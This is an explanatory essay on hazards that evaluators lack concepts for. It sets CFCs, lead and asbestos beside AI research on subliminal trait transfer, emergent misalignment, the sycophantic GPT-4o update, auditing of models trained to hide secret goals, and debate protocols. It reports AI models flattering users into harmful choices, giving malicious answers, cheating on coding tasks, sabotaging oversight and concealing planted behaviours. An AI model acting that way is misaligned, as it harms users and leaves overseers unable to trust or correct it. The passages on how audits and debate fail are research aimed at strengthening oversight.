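If evaluators give two outputs the same mark, their approval alone does not decide which one an AI system learns to produce, but it does affect which faults remain after training. Suppose that 20% of a system's answers have a fault that evaluators recognise and another 2% have a fault that they do not. If training removes 19 out of every 20 recognised faults and none of the others, 1% of answers will still have a recognised fault and 2% will have an unrecognised one.

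| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a recognised fault | 20% | 1% |
| Answers with an unrecognised fault | 2% | 2% |
| Share of all faults that evaluators miss | 9% | 67% |

The system is much better than it was, with 3% of its answers faulty instead of 22%. But the people in charge cannot see two-thirds of the remaining faults, so they would put the rate at 1%. Training would leave the system worse than before only if it also made the hidden fault more common, for instance because answers with that fault were more appealing.

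A similar filter can act on an AI system's training data. One of Wentworth's readers imagined that 99 of every 100 people who invent a fusion reactor see that it could become a bomb and keep quiet, while the other publishes. A model trained to imitate published work would then imitate the one who missed the danger.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute apply the argument to safety research. A leading proposal for making superhuman AI safe is to have AI systems do more and more of this research themselves. The researchers argue that the results could look convincing and be badly wrong, even if no system was trying to deceive anyone. Because training rewards research that human judges approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those that judges are least likely to catch.

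The Institute's researchers also expect AI systems to make mistakes that do not resemble human ones. In their example, an AI researcher builds a test of whether another model is secretly scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test can read the name and learn what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer might not think to look for it. The mistake is easy to fix once somebody points it out, so it is another example of a question nobody thought to ask. More seriously, they think that future safety arguments might rest on concepts so unlike human ones that people could not follow the arguments.

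AI systems may also have the same blind spots as each other, because they share training data and methods. Suppose ten checks each have a 50% chance of missing a hazard. If the checks are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 1,000 times. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, all ten may miss it half the time, and their agreement will make people more confident that there is no hazard.

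Bowkis and colleagues support these claims mainly by reasoning. They cite present systems that produce convincing but false proofs, but people already know to look for false proofs. They propose experiments on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, using the experts' answers to measure how often the non-experts are fooled. Such experiments could show how often evaluators miss a harm that someone else can name, but not how often they miss harms that the experts would miss too.

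CFCs went through a comparable selection. Ammonia and sulphur dioxide, used in older refrigerators, dissolve easily in water, which is part of why they sting the eyes and throat and also lets rain wash them out of the air. By looking for a non-irritating, unreactive gas, Midgley's team ruled out the properties that would have removed it from the atmosphere. A stricter search for an inert gas would not have avoided the problem and might well have made it worse. Thalidomide may be a second case, if George Somers was right that it seemed harmless in animals because so little of it dissolved in the body. A test that favours drugs with a high lethal dose will also favour drugs that the animal does not absorb.

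The comparison has limits. Midgley tried a handful of gases, whereas training repeatedly scores an AI system's answers and adjusts the system each time, so training could find the gaps in an evaluation much more thoroughly. But developers can retrain a system once they recognise the fault, while nobody could recall the CFCs already released.

### Would faster progress leave less time to find out?

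MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over ten years. Even on their cautious assumptions, AI effort would grow about ten-million-fold, which leaves a wide margin for delays caused by experiments and equipment.

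The forecast depends on AI that can do researchers' jobs, and companies report some progress toward that. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic said that in August 2026 its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development, meaning they did most of a task while a person supervised. Anthropic was rating its own product, and much of the work was software, which is among the easiest kinds of research to speed up.

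To illustrate such a pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. But fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, would speed up much more than those that need slow experiments, such as drug development. Human decisions would lag as well. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they have to give 15 days' notice.

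The effect on hazards depends on how much of the delay is spent waiting for the harm to appear. Suppose invention and hazard research both run ten times faster, but bodies and children develop no faster than before. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and Needleman measured its harm 56 years later. About seven of those years were unavoidable, since children have to grow old enough to lose their baby teeth and sit tests. Research ten times as fast would cut the other 49 years to 4.9, so discovery would take about 12 years. In that time, inventors would bring out as many new products as they used to in about 120 years.

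| Harm | Time to discovery | Unavoidable wait | Products released before discovery, in years' worth at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs: ozone loss, 1931–1974 | 43 years | None | 43 |
| Leaded petrol: lower IQ, 1923–1979 | 56 years | About 7 years | About 120 |
| Asbestos: mesothelioma, 1879–1960 | 81 years | About 40 years | About 440 |
| Thalidomide: malformed limbs, 1957–1961 | 4 years | About 8 months | About 10 |

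Faster science would keep up with faster invention for CFCs, because Molina and Rowland predicted the damage from laboratory data before anyone could see it, but it would fall far behind for mesothelioma. The figures are crude and leave out the time needed to build factories and win customers, which would slow people's exposure.

Hazard science could also speed up more than the table assumes. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to replace some physical experiments, including some on how the body processes drugs, and AI researchers could search old data for patterns that people missed. AI systems might suggest which questions to ask. These methods work best for harms that follow from known chemistry or biology. Simulating how asbestos causes cancer, for example, requires already knowing a good deal about cancer.

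MacAskill and Moorhouse say that their list of dangers leaves out technologies nobody has imagined, "which might be most of them". They do not claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than slow progress.

### Reasons to expect less trouble

People can often judge things they could not make. Someone who has no idea how to build a refrigerator can tell whether it keeps the milk cold. Paul Christiano, who helped develop scalable oversight methods, thinks this is generally true, according to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's 2024 account of their disagreement. If he is right, people can safely hand difficult work to AI and check the results.

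Wentworth replies that if he studied almost any object in his house closely, he would find it bad in some way he had not noticed. Buyers do not know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. One reader, by contrast, reported that learning more about popular products mostly revealed good points that had not been obvious. Nobody has counted how many products have hidden flaws. Wentworth thinks a count is possible but would take a great deal of work, because someone would have to investigate many products in depth.

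The history of CFCs suggests that a specific claim of harm is easier to check than a general claim of safety. It took more than forty years for anyone to name the hazard, but within about a year of the 1974 paper two groups had flown balloons and confirmed part of its prediction. Nobody could have checked that the gases were harmless in every respect, because nobody had a list of the ways they could do harm. Christiano's view is therefore strong when someone can point to a flaw, and much weaker when evaluators must judge whether anything at all is wrong. An evaluator can also reject work she cannot follow, which removes many risks but not those in work she follows and misjudges.

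Another of Wentworth's readers suspected that accident rates have been falling for centuries, as people learn how accidents happen and take more care. If so, the total risk can stay small forever. For example, if the chance of some disaster is 1% this year and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the yearly chances add up to 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2, so the chance that it ever happens is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. At a constant 1% a year, the disaster would be 63% likely within a century.

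Accident statistics count only the harms that people recognise, though. In 1925 the president of the American Public Health Association found nothing in the figures for large cities that would justify banning leaded petrol. Life expectancy is a better measure because it reflects deaths from every cause, recognised or not. It rose in the United States and Britain through the decades when lead and asbestos were widely used, which is good evidence that the benefits of new technology have so far outweighed its unrecognised harms. This rise doesn't show that the yearly risk will keep shrinking if new technologies multiply.

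None of the four historical harms came close to destroying civilisation, and the worst of them were slow enough for people to respond, but this was partly luck. Halon 1301, a firefighting gas, contains bromine and destroys about ten times as much ozone, weight for weight, as CFC-11. It does not burn and is not very poisonous, so it would probably have passed the tests of 1930. If refrigerators and spray cans had used a gas like that, the ozone layer would have thinned much faster, at a time when nobody was looking for it. Nobody would have survived to record a harm that killed everyone, so the historical record is also bound to look reassuring.

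Bowkis and colleagues agree that most fields recover from their errors. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the ether, but experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues make an exception for research into whether a superhuman AI system is safe to release, because a mistake there might leave no chance to try again. That exception is narrow, since people could normally notice the damage from an AI system's flawed drug, refrigerant or piece of software and withdraw the product, though perhaps only after decades of harm.

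## Have AI systems already surprised their evaluators with a new kind of harm?

There is some direct evidence that AI output could carry harms nobody can name, because language models surprised their developers several times in 2025. Researchers found that one model could pick up another's preferences from lists of numbers, and that training a model on faulty computer code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much.

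### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

Developers often take a finished model and train it further on a smaller set of examples, which they call fine-tuning. The examples may come from another model. In this way a company can give a small, cheap model (the student) some of the abilities of a large one (the teacher). In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire traits of its teacher that appear nowhere in the examples, and they called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

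1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love a particular animal, such as the owl.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They throw away every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same model as the teacher, but never receives the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

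The lists of numbers look random. One example in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) continues 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. But students trained on the owl-loving teacher's lists chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the unmodified model did, as Gisler, He and Qiu recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). Cloud and colleagues also used teachers that gave malicious answers, and the students of those teachers became malicious too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

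In a control experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the student did not pick up the trait from the teacher's lists of numbers when the two came from different base models. This counts against the obvious explanation that the lists contain a coded message about owls, because such a code should have worked on any student.

A toy example shows how the effect can arise without a code. A model has only two parameters, p and q, which are the adjustable numbers that determine its answers. Both start at 1. Its answers about lists depend on p + q, while its liking for owls depends on p alone. If the teacher's p is 1.2 and its q is still 1, its lists reflect a sum of 2.2. Training the student to match that sum raises both p and q to 1.1, because both affect the sum equally. The student's liking for owls has then risen half as far as the teacher's, although no example mentioned owls. In a different base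 model, the answers about lists might depend on other parameters, and matching them would leave p unchanged.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for a student that starts from the same parameters as its teacher. Let d be the gap between the teacher's parameters and the student's, and let J record how much each output changes when each parameter changes. If the gap is small, their outputs differ by Jd. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. The part of that movement that points towards the teacher is proportional to:

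d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student further from the teacher, whatever the examples are about. The proof does not establish how far the student moves or whether a trait will show up in its answers.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approximation to explain an experiment with handwritten digits. A teacher model learned to read the digits, and a student model learned only to copy meaningless extra outputs the teacher produced when shown random noise. The student then read digits much better than chance, but only if it had started from the teacher's initial parameters.

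### How reliable the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. They found none in Llama 3.1, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports a meaningful effect in only one of the four models it tested. The effect can also depend on the instruction given before a conversation. In one of Nief's tests, student models were told during fine-tuning that they were ChatGPT. They mentioned wolves in 97.9% of their answers when given the same instruction again, but in only 0.9% when the instruction named another model. An evaluator who used only the second instruction would have missed the effect.

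Nief and colleagues also attributed the effect to LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original unchanged. In their tests, the transfer was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. Feng and colleagues repeated the tests, adjusting the speed of training for each size, and found that smaller add-ons transferred the trait more strongly, with no peak in the middle. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on answered "cat" 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full retraining, which needs far more examples to have the same effect. Developers might have expected the opposite, since a smaller add-on seems to leave less room for unwanted changes. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models, so the original control did not hold completely.

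Gisler and colleagues tested whether someone who reads the examples could notice anything. They gave the teacher ordinary sentences to rephrase, and a second model discarded any version that strayed from the original meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral one. The effect was still 18.1 points when every sentence insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and no human checked the paraphrases systematically. But the result suggests that reading examples one at a time, however carefully, is the wrong way to look for this effect.

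*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe habits can also pass between AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It raises the possibility that the signal lies in which examples survive filtering. If so, an auditor could correctly approve every example and still miss the effect of the whole collection, much as doctors could not tell which individual children leaded petrol had injured.

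Of the three surprises, subliminal learning is the strongest candidate for a missing concept. Evaluators knew that a student model could copy what its teacher wrote, but nobody had described a trait passing between them through unrelated data. It could still arguably be called an unapplied concept, because the proof above needs only calculus and companies were already training models on one another's output. Somebody could have predicted the effect without running an experiment. The harm from CFCs was similarly predictable by 1973.

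Most remedies require knowing which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. They have one teacher write examples for several unrelated tasks, fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each set, and compare how the parameters change. The changes from learning skills such as coding vary from task to task, whereas the hidden trait should change the parameters in much the same way every time, so the method divides the average change in each direction by its variance. A skill with an average change of 10 and a variance of 25 scores 0.4, while a trait with an average of only 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100.

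This recovered the planted animal preferences without any information about them, but the calculation always picks out some direction, even when there is no hidden trait. Someone then has to amplify that direction in the model, read its answers and decide what has changed. The change is easy to spot when the model starts mentioning owls in answers about other things, but a reader would struggle to interpret a change she had no concept for.

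### Malicious answers from a model trained on faulty code

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, were studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The examples did not point out the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as the researchers expected, but it also rated its own alignment with human values at only 40 out of 100.

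The team's first check was to ask for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. A safety reviewer might well have stopped there. But when they asked it harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, it suggested taking expired medication, and in other answers it said that AI should enslave people. They called this emergent misalignment. The controls and later experiments help to narrow down the cause:

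| Fine-tuning examples | Malicious answers |
|---|---|
| None (unmodified GPT-4o) | Almost none |
| Insecure code | 20% on selected questions, 5.9% on a larger set |
| Secure code | No effect |
| Insecure code presented as educational | No effect |
| Numbers such as 666 | Yes, rate not given |
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice | Up to 40% |

The two controls that used code, described in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), suggest that the flawed code alone was not responsible, because the same kind of code had no effect when there was an innocent reason for it.

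A team at Imperial College London produced the higher rates of misalignment by training models on bad advice. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) report in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that every model they tested was affected, including some very small ones. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, had thought that larger models might be more vulnerable, because GPT-4o was worse affected than two smaller OpenAI models. The Imperial results suggest that a model's size matters less than the choice of training examples.

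The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict emergent misalignment in a pre-registered survey. This is better evidence of surprise than people's memories, because people often claim after a discovery that anyone could have predicted it. No such survey exists for CFCs or thalidomide.

The experts had the concept of a model that gives malicious answers, but they did not expect training on insecure code to produce one. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that people describe the training as "producing insecure code" and the result as "being generally evil", descriptions that have little in common. As with lung cancer from asbestos, experts had a concept of the harm but not of its cause.

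### Disputed causes and partial remedies

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. Correct advice did not produce it. They then compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Among about two million patterns, they found ten that strongly controlled the malicious answers, including one they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in an unmodified GPT-4o made the model malicious, and weakening it in an affected model suppressed the behaviour. They argue that models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their original training text, and that the bad examples bring out an unpleasant one.

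Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice without becoming malicious in general, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, becoming generally malicious fits the training examples with a smaller change to the parameters and is also more stable.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation. They used the original model's internal representations to measure how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning examples. The more similar the question, the more malicious the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Rewriting the same material in a different format, such as turning advice into code, cut the effect by about half. The behaviour may therefore be less mysterious than it seemed. But the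 researchers knew what they were looking for, as did the people who wrote British drug-testing rules after thalidomide, so the study does not show that anyone would have made the measurement in 2024.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the other side. Blocking a small set of internal patterns during fine-tuning reduced malicious answers from 27.7% to zero. The researchers acknowledge that a general improvement in the model's behaviour could have produced the same result, though a separate team's comparison with random patterns counts against this explanation. The cause is still disputed.

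The remedies look promising but have problems. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect with about 200 harmless examples. Yet *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that an apparently rapid recovery in its own experiments was largely due to differences in answer length. Once the researchers controlled for length, they could repeatedly turn the models malicious and then harmless again. Soligo and colleagues describe another remedy, inoculation prompting, as surprisingly effective. It involves telling the model during training that it is making mistakes.

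The penalty that keeps bad behaviour narrow may also make a model more likely to pick up hidden traits. Feng and colleagues found that similar penalties, which hold a model close to its original state, strengthened subliminal learning. A developer who knew only about emergent misalignment could therefore add the penalty as a sensible precaution and increase a hazard she had not heard of.

Overall misalignment rates also don't fully measure the harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates can behave very differently, and that a low rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours. In OpenAI's experiments, for example, models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks showed no broad misalignment, but they did show more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

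### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version agreed with people far too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it not only flattered people but also encouraged doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and the model wrote lines celebrating hunger. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the old version.

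OpenAI had changed several things at once, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal rewarded flattery that users did not regard as a fault. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery under control.

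OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the technical term for excessive agreement. The company also gave the update to a small group of users first. A staged release of this kind would have exposed the harm caused by thalidomide, but this one measured whether people liked the model. Flattery raises that score, so the harm counted in the update's favour. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", and their concerns were mainly about its tone. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

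The concept of sycophancy already existed. A post by Anthropic's alignment researchers lists it among common failures of AI systems and cites a 2023 study of it. OpenAI had discussed the risk internally and discouraged sycophancy in its published rules for model behaviour. This was a case of an unasked question. It was also close to an overruled warning, but the testers did not name the harm, so their warning was vaguer than William Mansfield Clark's letter about lead.

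OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block future releases over concerns about behaviour, even when the numbers looked good. The new tests deal with a harm that the company can now name. Blocking a release over such concerns is closer to what Frances Kelsey did at the FDA, since it lets a reviewer stop a product that seems wrong before she can say what the problem is.

### Why the surprises came to light quickly

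GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and Betley's team published its findings the following February. Users noticed the flattery within days. Recognition took 56 years for lead and 81 for mesothelioma. This comparison slightly understates the delay for AI, because the training techniques are older than the models. Betley's team found a weaker form of emergent misalignment in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, so the hazard had probably existed for some time before anyone looked for it. Earlier student models may likewise have inherited traits that nobody tested for.

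AI researchers can experiment on a new kind of harm more quickly and safely than doctors could. Soligo and colleagues could fine-tune a model on a single processor in a few minutes to an hour, then change one variable and repeat the test. A comparable experiment with thalidomide would have injured children, and one with asbestos would have taken decades. Many of the AI experiments used small models that anyone can download, so other teams could check the claims within months.

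The experiments and the flattering update all involved models that were weaker than their evaluators in many respects. Once someone asked the right question, an ordinary reader could see that the answer was malicious or absurdly flattering, or that it mentioned owls for no reason. An evaluator judging a superhuman design for a drug or a material might ask the right question and still be unable to tell a bad answer from a good one, and none of these cases tested that situation. Soligo and colleagues did not consider emergent misalignment itself very concerning, because it is so obvious. They were more worried about undiscovered ways that training might change a model.

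## Can AI assistants supply the concepts human evaluators lack?

An evaluator could ask an AI assistant to look for hazards that she has no concept for. The assistant would have to find the hazard, report it, and give her some way to check the report. If Thomas Midgley had used such an assistant in 1930, it would have had to work out that CFCs release chlorine in the stratosphere, tell him this even though he had asked only about fire and poison, and give him good reason to believe it. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would succeed only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

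### Finding a hazard that nobody has listed

AI companies already use AI agents to search other models for faults, which they call automated auditing. To test an auditor, researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether the auditor finds it. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that investigated a model with a secret goal. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. It found the goal in 13% of its attempts, and tended to get stuck on its early guesses. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Another agent found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations at once, but a person then had to read the many conversations it flagged as suspicious.

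Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of a model and trained the models not to admit them. An agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. The marking was generous, since the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. The extra tools helped much less with models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the gain largely disappeared when those models had also been trained more strictly not to confess.

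Planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in its internal activity, which simple tools can read. The tests also provide little evidence about whether an agent can supply concepts the evaluator lacks. Researchers can plant only faults they can describe, so the tests measure how well an agent answers questions the evaluator could already have asked.

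Other researchers compare two models and look for any difference. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) look for "unknown unknowns". Their method learns a dictionary of patterns that describes the internal activity of both models, with some entries reserved for each model alone. They compared a Chinese model, Qwen, with an American one, Llama, without searching specifically for political differences. The method found a pattern in Qwen for agreeing with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for asserting American superiority. Adjusting the Qwen pattern changed how much the model censored itself. They suggest that such a comparison could have caught the flattering GPT-4o update before its release, but nobody has shown this.

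Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that having a language model describe the differences between two models worked about as well as one method that reads internal patterns. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent writes its own questions, puts them to both models and assumes that the two are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. The agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helpline numbers when it refused to help with weapons, while the next version did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. It also found that a newer model kept naming the heroes of its short stories Elias Thorne. When the agent compared two copies of the same model, it rarely reported a difference. But when the team gave it a model that other researchers had trained to assume that every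 user was a woman, it found several real differences and missed that assumption.

These results show that an assistant can notice things that nobody put on a list, but somebody then has to recognise which of them matter. Anthropic warns that one comparison can turn up thousands of patterns, and *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that comparing a fine-tuned model with its original fails to isolate the unusual behaviour that auditors want to find. A program that compared CFC-12 with ammonia in 1930 might well have reported that CFC-12 lasted far longer in the air, but its users could have found that reassuring, as Lovelock did. A comparison also misses whatever the two products have in common, so comparing CFC-12 with CFC-11 would have revealed nothing about ozone.

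Wentworth objects more generally that oversight by AI misses any problem the AI does not come up with. The objection is weakest when the necessary concepts exist but nobody has applied them to the hazard. By 1973, an assistant trained on the literature of both atmospheric science and refrigeration would have had a good chance of connecting CFCs with ozone loss. In 1930, it would have had to discover the missing chemistry first. Some future systems may be able to make such discoveries, but doing well on tests with planted faults is no evidence that they can.

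### Getting the assistant to report what it knows

An assistant may also have information about a danger and not pass it on. In Wentworth's fusion scenario, the model would have told the user about the bomb if he had asked. Users could ask every time whether there is anything else worth knowing, but the answer helps only if training has produced a model that reports what it knows, and people may be unable to tell whether it has.

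Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while the owners watch through a camera. The system can predict very accurately what the camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. To predict the footage, the system has to take account of the trick, so it has information about the theft even though the footage looks normal. The owners would like to train a reporter, an extra component that answers questions using this information. They train it on cases where they know the answer, and two quite different reporters could result:

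| What has happened | Reporter that says what the system knows | Reporter that says what a person watching would think |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there, and the camera shows it | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| The diamond is gone, and the camera shows an empty stand | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| The diamond is gone, and the camera shows a picture of it | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

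The owners can check only the first two cases, and both reporters get full marks on those, so the marks cannot favour the honest one. If the training set included a case like the third, the owners would mark the honest answer wrong.

The problem gets harder if the system's picture of the world contains nothing that corresponds neatly to the owners' word "diamond", perhaps because it tracks atoms or something stranger. Somebody then has to find out which of its internal states count as the diamond being there. With an unrecognised hazard, the humans lack the concept. An assistant in 1930 might have represented CFC-12 in terms of reaction rates that no chemist had measured. Midgley could not have asked it about ozone depletion, but he could have asked whether the gas would end up hurting people. An honest reporter would have said yes, whereas one that imitated human judgement would have said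 no, as every toxicologist of the time would have.

People usually have a word for the final injury even when they have none for how it comes about, which makes the problem well worth solving. But training on human approval could still discourage an assistant from answering honestly. An evaluator who had never heard of ozone depletion might mistake a warning about it for an error and mark it down, and enough such marks would teach the assistant to stop giving the warning.

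Christiano, Cotra and Xu tried many ways of favouring the honest reporter, such as penalising complicated reporters, but for each they could imagine a system that would defeat it. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, ran a prize contest in early 2022 that attracted nearly 200 proposals. The center awarded prizes, but no proposal solved the problem in every case they could imagine.

Researchers have made more progress on narrower versions of this problem. Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in a question, then trained a simple classifier to judge from the models' internal activity which answers were true. On a standard measure of separating true from false, the classifier recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on. So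 a model can represent the right answer internally while giving the wrong one, and outsiders can sometimes detect it. But the researchers trained the classifier on answers they already knew to be right, which nobody can do for a hazard that people have not yet described.

Results from the models that Sheshadri and colleagues built are less encouraging. Before the training against confession, many of these models readily admitted their hidden behaviour when asked, which suggests that they had information about it. The researchers tried to elicit this information by shifting the models' internal activity towards a pattern derived from honest answers, but the auditing agent's success rate fell from 35.5% of runs to 22.3%. The agent succeeded in 53.2% of runs when another model prepared varied prompts that got the audited model to write the next message as if it were the user.

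### Checking what the assistant says

An honest warning is of little use to an evaluator who cannot tell it from a false one. Wentworth compares the evaluator to a medieval lord whose two advisers disagree about gunpowder. The lord knows too little to judge which adviser is right, and he would have the same trouble choosing better advisers. He could at least ask for a demonstration, since gunpowder explodes at once. No quick demonstration could settle a disagreement about whether a gas thins the ozone layer over fifty years.

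In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges who won. In a common recursive version, one debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, the opponent challenges one of them, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check. If each round halves the argument, 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long piece of code. The opponent says that one function gives a wrong result, the dispute narrows to a library that the function uses, and the judge only has to look up which version of the library is installed.

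Debate can fail when a debater uses an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can locate. Take a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into 1,000 ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so they know the argument contains a false claim. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. At most two of the ranges contain a factor, so an honest opponent who has to guess which claim is false will pick a true one at least 99.8% of the time and lose the debate.

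Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore give the opponent an easier job:

1. The prover breaks her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each of them is to be true. He does not have to find the false one.
3. The prover picks one and says whether his figure is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until a person judges the last one.

The prover gains only when she is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and she gains more when the error is larger. Suppose she offers four claims, exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. She picks one and says that 75% is too low. Three times in four the claim is true and she gains 0.25, and one time in four it is false and she loses 0.75:

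¾ × 0.25 − ¼ × 0.75 = 0

On average, the prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw. The researchers prove that an honest estimator can ensure this in general, with computing power not much greater than the prover's, as long as the prover makes only a few claims in each round. The estimator's work grows at least eightfold with each extra claim.

They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only under two assumptions. She must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts do not add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then for some modest number ρ:

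chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, critics would have to overturn a quarter of those favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step could add up to certain failure. The protocol rejects such an argument even if it is true. The earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the present authors found and corrected the error.

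The proof does not help if neither debater comes up with the hazard, and it relies on a person who judges the last claim correctly. Even so, a prover who argued that CFC-12 was harmless would have to claim, somewhere, that her list of possible harms was complete. An estimator could give that claim a low probability without naming a missing harm, and the prover would then have to defend it. Frances Kelsey put Merrell in much the same position over thalidomide. The drawback is also the same, since a prover with a truly harmless gas might not be able to defend her list either.

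Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, doubt that existing forms of debate can settle whether an advanced AI system is safe. The answer would rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence that might all share one mistaken assumption, and they think nobody yet has a satisfactory way to combine such evidence in a debate. They add that experts may disagree even about the smaller claims involved.

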